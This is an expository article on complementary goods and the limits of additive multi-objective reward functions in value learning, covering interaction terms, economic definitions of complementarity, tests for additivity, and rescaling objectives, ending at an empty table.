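# Representing complementary goods in additive multi-objective rewards and value learning

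## What complementary goods and additive rewards are

Two goods are complementary when having one raises the value of having the other. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, and a camera and a lens are a milder one. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and an AI system trained on it learns to bring about outcomes with high numbers. Many reward functions are additive, meaning they score several things separately and add the scores. Additive rewards are easy to write down and inspect, but they seem unable to represent a good whose value depends on which other goods are present.

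Suppose someone has a printer and an ink cartridge. Each is worth a little to them on its own, perhaps as something to sell, but the two together let the person print.

| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| printer alone | 1 |
| ink alone | 1 |
| printer and ink | 10 |

A *bundle* is an outcome described by how much of each good it contains. The table has four bundles. An *objective* is one of the things a reward scores separately, such as the correctness or brevity of an answer. Here the objectives are the presence of a printer and the presence of ink. An *additive reward* is a sum of terms that each depend on only one objective. The simplest additive reward is the *weighted sum*, in which each term is a fixed weight times the objective's raw score.

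The *interaction term* measures how far two goods depend on each other. It is the value of the two together, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither:

$$10 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 8.$$

No additive reward can reproduce that 8. Let the reward be $f(p) + g(i)$, where $p$ is 1 if there is a printer and 0 if not, and $i$ does the same for ink. Its interaction term is

$$[f(1)+g(1)] - [f(1)+g(0)] - [f(0)+g(1)] + [f(0)+g(0)] = 0.$$

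Each quantity appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is zero whatever $f$ and $g$ are. The designer can only choose where to put the error. Scoring each item at its value alone gives 2 for the pair instead of 10. Scoring each at what it adds when the other is already there (9) gives 18 for the pair and 9 for a printer with no ink. The least-squares fit gives −2 for having neither item, 3 for each item alone and 8 for the pair, which is wrong by 2 in all four rows.

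Goods with a positive interaction term are complements, and goods with a negative one are *substitutes*. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates both with a travel agent in its section on factored utility. A flight and a hotel room for the same day are complements. Two outings on the same day are substitutes for a traveller who would enjoy only one of them, but they can become complements if they are close together and a long drive away, because two outings may justify the drive when one would not.

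The same textbook explains that people accept this restriction because it lets the designer ask about each objective without mentioning the others. The designer finds each objective's best and worst levels, scores the levels in between from 0 to 1, and then assesses one weight per objective. This only works if the gain from a better level is the same whatever else is in the bundle. The person whose values are in the table would say ink is worth 1 or 9, depending on whether they imagined having a printer.

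With more than two goods, the interaction between a pair can depend on the rest of the bundle. *Ultra valuations* (2017) therefore defines the complementarity of two items relative to a set of other items already held. For example, a printer and ink are strong complements for someone who has paper, but may hardly be complements otherwise. In an additive valuation, the complementarity of every pair is zero, whatever other items are held.

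### Rankings and lotteries

None of this yet shows that an additive reward would lead to a bad choice, because that depends on which choices the reward has to get right.

Suppose the sum only has to rank bundles that are certain to arrive. The table puts the pair first, the two single items level, and nothing last. If the printer and the ink get 1 point each, nothing scores 0, either item alone scores 1, and the pair scores 2, which gives the same order. The sum badly misstates how much better the pair is, but it still leads to the same choice of best available bundle. A sum can therefore rank some complementary goods correctly, but not others. If a left shoe alone and a right shoe alone are each worth exactly as much as nothing, $f$ and $g$ must both be flat, so the pair also scores no better than nothing.

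The reward may also have to guide choices between *lotteries*, which are options that give different bundles with stated probabilities. Lottery A gives the pair with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Lottery B gives either the printer alone or the ink alone, with equal chances. With the table's values, A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 1. But both lotteries give a one-half chance of getting a printer and a one-half chance of getting ink. The expected value of an additive reward depends only on those separate chances, so every additive reward gives A and B the same expected value.

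The error also changes how much risk is worth taking. According to the table, a one-in-ten chance of the pair is as good as a printer for certain, but under the sum that ranked the bundles correctly, the chance would have to be one in two. An agent that maximises expected reward faces such choices whenever its actions have uncertain results, so a reward that ranks all certain outcomes correctly can still lead it to choose wrongly. Representation theorems give the exact conditions under which a sum fits a ranking or fits choices between lotteries.

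### Two senses of complementarity in economics

Economists have used the word "complementary" in two senses, and only one of them is about interaction terms.

The older sense comes from Edgeworth and Pareto, who defined utility over amounts of goods. In this sense, two goods are complementary when having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. For a smooth utility $u(x,y)$, this means that the cross-derivative $\partial^2 u/\partial x\,\partial y$ is positive. The cross-derivative is the interaction term for very small changes in the two amounts.

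Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, rejected this test because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If all we know about a person is how they rank bundles, then any relabelling of utility that keeps the order is as good as the original. The algebra is in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (1934). Replace $u$ by $F(u)$, with $F$ increasing, and the cross-derivative becomes

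$$F'(u)\,u_{xy} + F''(u)\,u_x u_y .$$

The second part can have either sign and can outweigh the first. For positive amounts, the utilities $xy$, $\log x + \log y$ and $-1/(xy)$ rank all bundles identically, but their cross-derivatives are positive, zero and negative, respectively. In the printer example, changing the 10 in the table to 1.5 preserves the ranking but makes the interaction term −0.5, so the goods become substitutes.

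Seventy years later, Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, found the old objection essentially right but incomplete, since it dealt only with the sign of the interaction term at a single point. They proved the stronger result that any consistent ranking of a finite set of bundles, if more is always better, fits some utility function with no negative interaction term anywhere. The set must also contain, for any two of its bundles, the bundle with the larger amount of each good and the bundle with the smaller amount of each. A record of someone's choices among sure bundles therefore cannot show that the goods are complements unless something else fixes the scale of utility.

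Choices between lotteries can settle the sign of the interaction term. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications*, report that Paul Samuelson suggested judging complementarity on a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, meaning one whose expected value matches the person's choices between lotteries. These choices determine the utility except for its zero and its unit. Moving the zero leaves the interaction term unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies it by a positive number, so neither affects its sign. The 8 in the printer table is therefore meaningful if the values came from choices between lotteries, but it means very little if someone chose them only to match the order of the person's preferences.

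The problem of scale still leads to mistakes. *Ordinal Complementarity* (Almuzara, García-Vázquez and Mullins, 2026) discusses research on how children acquire skills, where a finding of complementarity can affect which children should get extra help. In its example, later skill is the sum of current skill, investment and noise, with no interaction. Applying a cutoff to this additive score can still make skill and investment look like substitutes or complements. If success means finishing high school, they can look like substitutes, because the able children would mostly finish anyway. They can look like complements when the measure is finishing college, because the least skilled rarely finish with or without the investment.

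Almuzara and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which two inputs are complements only if the interaction term stays non-negative under every non-decreasing valuation of the outcome. Printer and ink would fail, because a valuation that gives 1 to any bundle worth more than nothing turns the table into 0, 1, 1, 1 and the interaction term into −1. Two shoes that are each worthless alone would pass. The stricter test suits a planner who does not know which valuation will apply, but a designer does not need it once the reward's scale is settled.

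The other sense of complementarity is about demand. In introductory textbooks, two goods are complements if people buy less of one when the price of the other rises. Hicks and Allen preferred a definition that removes the effect of becoming poorer. Under theirs, two goods are complements if people buy less of one when the price of the other rises and they receive just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. This definition rules out complements when there are only two goods, because a buyer who buys less of one and is no worse off must buy more of the other. Two goods can be complements only if there is a third good that the buyer can buy more of instead.

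Both versions have drawbacks. With ordinary price changes, Chambers and colleagues point out, one good can be a complement to a second without the second being a complement to the first. They also cite Samuelson's example of coffee, tea and sugar, in which sugar goes with both drinks but better with coffee. When tea gets cheaper, people switch from coffee and sugar sales may fall, although tea and sugar are complements to anyone who drinks tea. Weinstein's *Direct Complementarity* gives a different objection to the version with compensated income. Two of the three assets available to an investor can be substitutes but become complements when a fund that mixes all three replaces the third, even though the investor can still buy every earlier portfolio at the same price.

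More important for reward design, goods can be complements in demand even when utility is a plain sum. Let the utility of amounts $x$ and $y$ be $-1/x - 1/y$. With prices $p$ and $q$ and a budget $m$, the best purchase of the first good is $m/(p + \sqrt{pq})$, which falls as $q$ rises. The goods are therefore complements by the introductory textbook's test, even though their interaction term is zero. Hicks and Allen describe a similar case for compensated price changes, in which utility is a sum of three terms, one good has increasing marginal utility, and the other two are complements.

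So evidence that people buy two goods together, or buy less of one when the other's price rises, does not show whether an additive reward is adequate. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) distinguishes increasing differences, which applies to any function, from the price-based definition of complements, which applies only to demand. A reward function has no prices, so only the first definition, the interaction term, carries over to it.

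### Why value learning meets the problem

Value learning means trying to infer a reward from evidence about what people want, instead of writing it by hand. The designer has to choose a form for the reward before fitting it, and a sum over separate objectives is the obvious candidate.

In one forum discussion of human values, a poster called this habit "split-and-linearly-aggregate" and blamed it for many paradoxes about value. The poster noted that philosophers add up value this way across people, across the moments of a life, across possible futures weighted by probability, and across the different things one person cares about. A commenter replied that many valued experiences are conjunctive, meaning that one missing or spoiled part ruins the whole: an outfit that is perfect except for the shoes, a good party with one guest who will not leave you alone, or a song with terrible lyrics.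 In other experiences the values of the parts seem to multiply, as when something profound happens in the company of a partner.

These are anecdotes, and a sum with one large negative term would fit some of them. Adding works if bad lyrics take as much away from a dull tune as from a fine one, but if they take more away from the fine tune, the lyrics and the tune interact. I suspect most people would say that the parts of the party and the outfit interact in this way, but nobody in the discussion measured it.

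A commenter in the same discussion replied that theorems justify two of the four sums, but conceded the point about the other two, which are over moments and over the things a person values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising a probability-weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi showed that if a group's preferences meet the same conditions and respect unanimous agreement among its members, the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

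The concession is what matters for additive rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies adding across possible outcomes but places no limit on the utility of each outcome, so utilities of 0, 1, 1, 10 are as acceptable as 0, 1, 1, 2. Harsanyi's theorem likewise allows any interactions within each person's own utility. The printer's owner has coherent preferences that no sum over the two goods can describe, which contradicts another participant's claim that the only alternative to aggregation is incoherence.

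Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends addition more directly. He thinks that whenever a sum fails, we should look for a value we left out. For example, he likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once. He doesn't count this as a failure of addition, because he also values being able to focus, which the original list omitted. He treats Kant's view that happiness is good only in the virtuous the same way, and says the missing value is people getting what they deserve.

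In the printer example, we can do this by adding a third objective, being able to print, worth 8 points. The pair now scores 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, so the reward is a sum again. But the new objective is present exactly when both goods are, so its 8 points are the interaction term. This is consistent with Schwarz's view, since he offers additivity as a rule for organising our thinking about value and says it is compatible with any assignment of values to complete outcomes. But a designer whose objectives are already fixed still has to determine whether the reward is additive in those objectives.

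Schwarz's test for a forgotten value can also miss one. He takes the real requirement to be separability, meaning that swapping one component for another should always move the total in the same direction. Printer and ink meet this requirement because adding ink is an improvement with or without a printer. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a value is missing from the list, but a choice between lotteries A and B does.

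If no better list can be found, Schwarz allows treating the complete outcome as a single bearer of value. This is always possible, but it can require many more numbers. With ten goods that are each either present or absent, and the empty bundle set at zero, an additive reward needs ten numbers, while a separate value for every other bundle needs 1,023.

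## Testing whether a sum can fit the preferences

Before choosing the terms of an additive reward, a designer can test whether any such reward fits a person's preferences. The reversal test and the cancellation test use choices between guaranteed bundles. If the preferences fail either test, no sum can even rank those bundles correctly. The lottery test uses choices under risk, and preferences over many complementary goods fail only this test.

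With two goods, a sum here means $f(x)+g(y)$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions. If no such sum fits the preferences, rescaling each objective, for example by taking logarithms of the scores, won't produce one, because it only replaces $f$ and $g$ with other functions.

### The reversal test

Ask whether the better level of one good depends on the level of another. In a well-known example that Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, take from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers white wine to red with fish but red to white with meat. If $f$ scores the wine and $g$ the main course, a sum would need

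$$f(\text{white})+g(\text{fish}) > f(\text{red})+g(\text{fish}),$$
$$f(\text{red})+g(\text{meat}) > f(\text{white})+g(\text{meat}).$$

The course's score cancels from each line. The fish preference then requires white wine to score higher than red, while the meat preference requires it to score lower. No sum can satisfy both, even when the dinner involves no uncertainty.

Preferences that never reverse in this way have *preferential independence*, which means that the ranking of levels of some goods does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Every sum has this property because the terms for the fixed goods are the same on both sides of a comparison and cancel.

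A reversal rules out a sum, but it doesn't show that the goods are complements. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, describes someone choosing dinners for two nights who ranks the options, from worst to best, as chicken twice, steak twice, chicken then steak, and steak then chicken. This person prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak. They want variety, so the two steaks are closer to substitutes than to complements.

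With three or more goods, a designer also needs to test trade-offs between two goods at different levels of a third. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of a school that marks students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and language, and cares most about science. Among students with 40 in mathematics, the school prefers 90 in physics and 60 in language to 60 in physics and 90 in language, because good physics makes up for weak mathematics. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it has the opposite preference. A higher mark in any one subject is always an improvement, so a designer who varied only one subject at a time would miss this reversal.

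Ties count as well. If raising one good makes no difference at one level of the other good but is an improvement at another level, no sum fits. This is how *perfect complements* fail. These are goods that are useful only in fixed proportion, such as left and right shoes, so the value of amounts $x$ and $y$ is $\min(x,y)$. Take any two amounts $a<b$ and consider the four bundles they form:

1. $(a,a)$ and $(b,a)$ are both worth $a$, so $f(a)+g(a)=f(b)+g(a)$ and therefore $f(a)=f(b)$.
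2. Adding $g(b)$ to both sides gives $f(a)+g(b)=f(b)+g(b)$, so the sum makes $(a,b)$ tie with $(b,b)$.
3. But $(a,b)$ is worth $a$ and $(b,b)$ is worth $b$, which is more.

The proof needs bundles in which each good is sometimes the scarce one. If someone always has more right shoes than left, the value of every bundle is the number of left shoes, which is a sum with $g=0$. Data from that person would make perfect complements look additive until they had fewer right shoes than left.

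With two goods, each present or absent, a ranking only needs to pass the reversal test for a sum to fit it. The four bundles allow 75 rankings, including ties, and a sum fits 17 of them. Fishburn sets this count as an exercise. If adding either good always improves a bundle, only three rankings are possible, because either one good alone is better than the other or they tie. A sum fits all three, which is why it could rank the printer and ink bundles correctly.

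### The cancellation test

Once goods come in more than two levels, a ranking can pass the reversal test and still fit no sum. Suppose shoes have a small resale value in addition to their use in pairs, so that

$$u(x,y)=\min(x,y)+0.1(x+y).$$

More of either good is now always an improvement, and no reversal can occur. But the following bundles tie:

- $(10,1)$ and $(1.75,1.75)$ are both worth 2.1.
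- $(1.75,10)$ and $(18.25,1)$ are both worth 2.925.

If a sum matched this ranking, the ties would give

$$f(10)+g(1)=f(1.75)+g(1.75),$$
$$f(1.75)+g(10)=f(18.25)+g(1).$$

Adding the two equations and cancelling $f(1.75)$ and $g(1)$, which appear on both sides, gives $f(10)+g(10)=f(18.25)+g(1.75)$. So $(10,10)$ would have to tie with $(18.25,1.75)$, but their actual values are 12 and 3.75.

Few people could report such exact ties, but strict preferences work just as well. The same person prefers $(2,2)$ to $(10,1)$, by 2.4 to 2.1, and $(25,1)$ to $(2,10)$, by 3.6 to 3.2. Adding the corresponding inequalities shows that any sum that fits both preferences must rank $(25,2)$ above $(10,10)$. But the person prefers $(10,10)$, by 12 to 4.7.

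The failure doesn't depend on the sharp corner in the minimum. Fishburn's example uses the smooth formula $xy+x^y$, with $x$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 and $y$ equal to 1, 3 or 5. Here $(2,1)$ ties with $(1,3)$ at 4, and $(1,5)$ ties with $(3,1)$ at 6. If a sum fit these preferences, $(2,5)$ would have to tie with $(3,3)$, but the formula gives them 42 and 36.

The general rule is called the Thomsen condition. If $(x,w)$ ties with $(z,v)$, and $(z,u)$ ties with $(y,w)$, then $(x,u)$ must tie with $(y,v)$. Every sum satisfies it, because when the two equalities are added, the terms for $z$ and $w$ appear once on each side and cancel.

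#### Debreu's theorem

The tests so far can only show that no sum fits. Debreu's 1960 theorem gives conditions under which passing them guarantees that a sum exists. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), a reprint of the original paper, treats the problem as plane geometry. If a sum fits, measuring one good by $f$ and the other by $g$ turns the curves joining equally good bundles into parallel straight lines. Debreu credits Thomsen with first working out when this is possible, though only for smooth curves.

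The theorem makes some technical assumptions. The person can rank all bundles consistently, the levels of each good vary without gaps, small changes in a bundle never cause jumps in the ranking, and every good matters. Under these assumptions:

- With two goods, a sum fits exactly when the ranking satisfies preferential independence and the cancellation condition.
- With three or more goods, a sum fits exactly when preferential independence holds for every group of goods. Nobody needs to check cancellation separately.

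The resulting terms are unique except that each can have its own zero and all of them share an arbitrary unit.

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave an algebraic version in 1971, building on earlier work by Luce and Tukey. It replaces the assumptions about gaps and jumps with two assumptions about trade-offs. *Solvability* means that a change in one good can be offset exactly by changing another. Unrestricted solvability is a strong assumption because it implies that each good can be arbitrarily valuable and arbitrarily harmful, but Fishburn reports that Luce found a weaker version that avoids this. The *Archimedean* condition means that no difference in value is infinitely large compared with another. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988), Wakker argues that the algebraic approach is preferable to Debreu's more customary one.

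The algebraic version also shows how to measure the terms once the ranking has passed the cancellation test. The procedure starts from a base bundle $(x_0,y_0)$ and a slightly better level $y_1$ of the second good. It then finds the level $x_1$ for which $(x_1,y_0)$ ties with $(x_0,y_1)$, the level $x_2$ for which $(x_2,y_0)$ ties with $(x_1,y_1)$, and so on. Each new level of the first good is worth one unit more than the last, where the unit is the value of the step from $y_0$ to $y_1$. By the Archimedean condition, the steps eventually pass any bundle. If the ranking had failed the test, different choices of unit would give conflicting measurements.

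#### Why a third good helps

It may seem odd that adding a good makes the test easier. The reason is that the third good can measure changes in the other two. Take the two ties in the Thomsen condition, and let the person also have an amount of money $a$. Find another amount $s$ such that $(z,w,s)$ ties with $(x,w,a)$. The change in money now exactly makes up for the change from $x$ to $z$. Preferential independence lets us replace any level that both sides of a tie share, which gives three more ties:

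- $(x,u,a)$ ties with $(z,u,s)$. This is the tie that defined $s$, with the shared $w$ changed to $u$.
- $(z,u,s)$ ties with $(y,w,s)$. We assumed this tie for the first two goods, and both sides have the same money.
- $(y,w,s)$ ties with $(y,v,a)$. Both $(z,w,s)$ and $(z,v,a)$ tie with $(x,w,a)$, so they tie with each other, and we can change the shared $z$ to $y$.

Together these make $(x,u,a)$ tie with $(y,v,a)$, which is what the cancellation condition demands.

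Adding a third good can reveal a hidden interaction between two others by producing a reversal. Suppose the printer's owner values each dollar at one point, whatever else they have. Without ink, the printer is worth 1, so they would rather have \$5 than the printer. With ink, the printer adds 9, so they would rather have the printer. The owner's preferences pass the reversal test when the only goods are the printer and ink, but fail it when money is included. A reward that also subtracts a cost has the same problem, because its terms must value the printer on the same scale as the cost as well as rank the bundles.

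The shortcut requires a compensating amount $s$, which may not exist if the third good comes only in large lumps. Standard theories assume that every good is finely adjustable. Gonzales gives an example with only two finely adjustable goods, in which preferential independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that preferential independence alone is enough only if at least three goods are finely adjustable, and that adding the Thomsen condition lowers the number to two. Many reward objectives are coarse. If a reward scores whether an answer is correct, a grade from 1 to 5 and the answer's length, only the length is finely adjustable, so it would be a mistake to invoke Debreu's theorem just because there are three objectives.

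#### Testing a finite set of answers

A designer has only a finite list of comparisons, not a complete ranking. Fishburn gives an exact condition for a finite set of bundles: a sum fits unless some collection of the person's preferences cancels to a contradiction, as the shoe comparisons did. Finding a contradiction may require a long collection, and no fixed length is enough for every finite set.

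One of Fishburn's exercises shows why. Suppose each good has three levels, labelled 1, 2 and 3, and a person has compared only six bundles. They consider $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ equally good but think $(3,1)$ is better. The bundles $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ contain each level of each good exactly once, and so do $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,1)$. Every sum therefore gives the two groups the same total and cannot rank $(3,1)$ higher while keeping the other five equal. No comparison smaller than three bundles against three reveals the problem, and the same pattern with more levels needs correspondingly more bundles.

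A linear program can check for contradictions of any length at once. Its unknowns are the values $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, each stated preference becomes an inequality, and each tie becomes an equation. If the program has no solution, no sum fits the answers. Fishburn suggests this method, and also suggests deliberately looking for bundles that would break the condition. I would do both, because comparisons that never vary the suspect goods together will fit a sum very easily. People also make mistakes, so I would repeat the comparisons behind a contradiction before rejecting the additive form.

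### The lottery test

A sum that ranks sure bundles correctly can still give the wrong choices under risk, as lotteries A and B showed for the printer and ink. In the lottery test, the person chooses between two lotteries of the same kind. The first gives equal chances of both goods or neither, and the second gives equal chances of either good alone. The printer's owner values the first at 5 and the second at 1, but any sum values them equally, so no sum fits the owner's preferences over lotteries.

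Suppose a person's choices between lotteries match the expected value of some utility $u$. By Fishburn's theorem, $u$ is a sum if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probability for each level of each good. This property, called *additive independence*, means that only each good's own probabilities matter, not which goods occur together. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, state the same condition for any number of goods with finitely many levels. A person with additive independence also passes the other tests, because a sum that fits their choices between lotteries also fits their ranking of sure bundles.

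The condition covers infinitely many lotteries, but a designer needs to try only a few. Fishburn's example is a bridge whose cost and completion time are both uncertain. Fix a reference bundle, say \$100 million and 4 years. For any other cost $x$ and time $y$, compare these two lotteries:

- equal chances of (\$100 million, 4 years) and $(x,y)$;
- equal chances of (\$100 million, $y$) and ($x$, 4 years).

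If the person is indifferent for every $x$ and $y$, a sum fits. To see why, call the reference bundle $(r,s)$. Indifference means $u(x,y)+u(r,s)=u(x,s)+u(r,y)$, and rearranging gives

$$u(x,y)=u(x,s)+[u(r,y)-u(r,s)].$$

The first term depends only on $x$ and the bracket only on $y$, so this is already an additive reward. With five possible costs and five possible times, 16 comparisons are enough. The argument requires every combination of cost and time to be possible. Fishburn gives an exercise with six bundles, where some combinations can't occur, in which a person passes every such 50-50 comparison but no sum fits their preferences.

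With more than two goods, the test should compare each good in turn with all the others as a block. Testing only pairs while everything else stays at its reference level can miss an interaction. For example, a printer, ink and paper might be worth 10 together, while any smaller set is worth nothing. If the reference bundle is empty, any two of these goods look independent, because both lotteries are worthless without the third good. The block comparison reveals the interaction, because an equal chance of all three goods or nothing is worth 5, while an equal chance of only the printer or only the ink and paper is worth 0.

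#### What the test measures

The lottery test also measures the size of the interaction. Let each of the printer and the ink arrive with probability one half, and let $q$ be the probability that both arrive. The chance that neither arrives is then also $q$, and the chance of exactly one is $1-2q$. The expected value is

$$10q+1(1-2q)=1+8q.$$

The slope is 8, which is the interaction term. The lottery is worth 1 if the goods never arrive together, 3 if they arrive independently (so $q$ is one quarter), and 5 if they always arrive together. An additive reward gives the same expected value in all three cases, so an agent trained on it has no reason to make the printer and the ink arrive at the same time.

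Economists describe this as a preference about correlation. In 1975, Scott Richard defined a *multivariate risk-averse* person as one who prefers the one-or-the-other lottery to the both-or-neither lottery. In 1980, Epstein and Tanny linked preferences about correlation to the sign of the interaction term. With two goods and each good's own probabilities held fixed, a person never benefits from more correlation if and only if no interaction term is positive. Someone who always prefers more correlation treats the goods as complements, and someone whose preferences are additively independent is indifferent to correlation.

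However, a preference about correlation need not come from how the goods work together. Suppose someone may receive \$1,000 in each of two bank accounts, and their utility is the square root of the total. A dollar is equally useful in either account, so adding up the dollars ranks all sure bundles correctly. But this person prefers \$1,000 for certain, with utility 31.6, to equal chances of \$2,000 and nothing, with expected utility 22.4. They fail the lottery test because they dislike risk about their total wealth.

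For the same reason, a strong dislike of risk can hide that two goods work well together. The designer therefore has to decide whether the reward should include the person's attitude to risk. It should if the agent will maximise expected reward on the person's behalf, and the test then gives the right answer whatever the cause. If the person only wants the agent to rank finished products, failing the test doesn't matter.

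### How little a ranking shows about complements

Asking more questions about sure bundles can't replace the lottery test, because a ranking doesn't determine the scale of utility. Suppose more of each good is always better, and we number the bundles from worst to best, giving tied bundles the same number $k$. If we assign each bundle the utility $2^k$, a bundle is worth at least twice as much as any bundle ranked below it. The bundle with the larger amount of each good is then worth at least as much as the two mixed bundles combined, so every interaction term is positive. If we assign $-2^{-k}$ instead, the ranking stays the same but every interaction term is negative. For the printer, these utilities are 1, 2, 2, 4 and −1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.25.

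Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, also cover rankings in which more is never worse but may make no difference. Such a ranking fits a utility with no negative interaction terms exactly when it satisfies a condition that Milgrom and Shannon call *quasisupermodularity*. With two goods, this means that if more of one good is an improvement when there is little of the other, it must still be an improvement when there is a lot of the other.

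This condition is hard to fail. In an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and Echenique give an example that fails it, in which either of two items alone is better than nothing but having both is no better than having one. With two copies of the same door key, for instance, either copy opens the door and the second adds nothing, so no choice of scale can make the keys complements.

Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang show in *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* that requiring non-negative interactions among any number of goods, instead of just pairs, is a much stronger assumption but no easier to test, because it still doesn't rule out any ranking in which more is always better.

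These results concern the sign of the interaction and don't weaken the reversal and cancellation tests. A ranking can rule out zero interaction on every scale without determining whether the interaction is positive or negative. For example, the ranking for the shoes with a resale value fits one utility with only positive interactions and another with only negative ones, but it doesn't fit any sum.

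Assumptions about the shape of the reward can make rankings more informative. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, a shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second at prices of 2 and 1.1. At prices of 2.1 and 1, the shopper spends more in total and buys two units of the first good and one of the second. They prove that a utility cannot explain both purchases if it has diminishing returns (formally, is concave) and no negative interactions, although some utilities with only one of these properties can.

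The same purchases rule out any additive reward whose terms have diminishing returns. On the first trip the shopper could have afforded $(1.5,1)$ with money to spare, and on the second trip $(1.5,2)$. The purchases must therefore satisfy

$$f(1.5)+g(1)<f(1)+g(2),$$
$$f(1.5)+g(2)<f(2)+g(1).$$

Adding these gives $2f(1.5)<f(1)+f(2)$, so the step from 1.5 to 2 must be worth more than the step from 1 to 1.5, which contradicts diminishing returns. A designer who has already committed to concave terms can therefore reject a sum on evidence that a sum without that restriction could fit.

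### Choosing a reward from the results

Running the tests in the order given here makes sense because a reversal is the easiest failure to find and is enough to rule out every sum. A designer whose reward only has to rank bundles received with certainty can skip the lottery test. The table lists the consequences of each result.

| Result | Example | What it rules out | What can still work |
|---|---|---|---|
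| The better level of one good, or group of goods, depends on the others | Wine with fish or meat; perfect complements | Every sum, for sure bundles and for lotteries | A reward with terms for combinations of goods (a generalised additive model), or another non-additive form |
| No reversal, but some comparisons cancel to a contradiction | Shoes with a resale value | Every sum, for sure bundles and for lotteries | The same alternatives |
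| Sure bundles pass, but the person cares whether goods arrive together in a lottery | Printer and ink | Every sum whose expected value must guide risky choices | A sum, possibly after rescaling the objectives, if it only has to rank sure bundles; otherwise a non-additive reward |
| All three tests pass | Two goods whose interaction term is always zero | No additive form in general, though a weighted sum of the raw scores may still be wrong | An additive reward with a suitable function for each objective |

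## Rescaling each objective before summing

A weighted sum gives the same value to the hundredth left shoe as to the first. The simplest fix is to apply a function such as a square root or logarithm to each objective's score before summing, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The reward remains additive because each term still depends on only one objective.

Rescaling each objective before summing is enough to rank some complementary goods correctly. Suppose the value of a bundle $(x,y)$ is the product $xy$, which makes the goods complements. A plain sum ranks $(1,10)$ above $(4,4)$, by 11 to 8, although $(4,4)$ is worth more, by 16 to 10. The sum of logarithms, $\log x+\log y=\log(xy)$, ranks all bundles with positive amounts of both goods in the same order as the product.

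*Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) applies this equivalence to a model that must reduce several losses at once. It subtracts each loss from a fixed reference level and multiplies the resulting gaps. It proves that both this product and the sum of the gaps' logarithms increase when one loss falls and no other rises, provided every gap is positive. If two losses exceed their reference levels by 1 and 4, the gaps are −1 and −4. Their product is 4, the same as if both losses were below their reference levels by those amounts, and their logarithms are undefined.

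### The constant-elasticity family

The product lies between plain addition and perfect complements. Economists connect all three with the constant-elasticity family,

$$M_r(x,y)=\left(\frac{x^r+y^r}{2}\right)^{1/r}.$$

The power mean $\left(\frac{x^r+y^r}{2}\right)^{1/r}$ is the ordinary average at $r=1$, so it ranks bundles as the plain sum does. As $r$ approaches 0, it approaches $\sqrt{xy}$, which ranks them as the product does. As $r$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches $\min(x,y)$, the value of perfect complements. The outer power $1/r$ preserves the order of the sums when $r$ is positive and reverses it when $r$ is negative, which a minus sign on each term corrects. For every finite $r$, the power mean therefore ranks positive bundles as a sum of one curve per objective does. The terms are $-1/x$ and $-1/y$ for $r=-1$, and $-1/x^2$ and $-1/y^2$ for $r=-2$.

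How negative $r$ has to be depends on the comparison. Someone with 2 left shoes and 100 right shoes has only two pairs, so they should prefer $(3,3)$. With terms $-1/x$, the sum is −0.51 for $(2,100)$ and −0.67 for $(3,3)$, so $(2,100)$ wrongly ranks higher. With terms $-1/x^2$, the sums are −0.2501 and −0.2222, and $(3,3)$ ranks higher.

If $r=-s$ and one good grows without limit while the other stays at $a$, $M_r$ rises towards $2^{1/s}a$ but never reaches it. For $s=1$ the limit is $2a$, so two left shoes and enough right shoes can score almost as high as four pairs. For $s=2$ the limit is about $1.41a$, so they always score lower than three pairs.

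The sum ranks $b$ pairs above $a$ pairs with any number of spare shoes if $s$ is at least $\log 2/\log(b/a)$. To rank 10 pairs above 9 however many spare shoes there are, $s$ has to be at least about 6.6, and to rank 100 above 99, at least about 69. With $n$ goods instead of two, $\log n$ replaces $\log 2$. No finite $s$ reproduces the ties between bundles with and without a spare shoe, because perfect complements fail the reversal test.

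Steep curves also create extreme risk aversion. With $s=7$, going from one pair to two improves the score about nine million times as much as going from nine pairs to ten. An agent that maximises the expected score would choose nine pairs for certain over a gamble that yields ten pairs but has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding only one. Someone who values each pair equally would take the gamble.

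### A shoe budget

Curves matter most when an agent has to divide limited effort between objectives. Suppose it has 12 units of effort, a left shoe takes 1 unit and a right shoe takes 2. At the best division, the last unit of effort adds the same reward whichever shoe it goes to. If the reward for $x$ left shoes and $y$ right shoes is $\log x + \log y$, another left shoe adds about $1/x$ per unit of effort and another right shoe adds about $1/(2y)$. These are equal when $x=2y$, and the budget $x+2y=12$ then gives 6 left shoes and 3 right shoes.

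The other rows use the same method, with equal weights and divisible shoes. Maximizing the plain sum means buying only the cheaper shoe. The row for the minimum, which is not a sum, shows what someone who wants pairs would buy.

| Term for each kind of shoe | Left | Right | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
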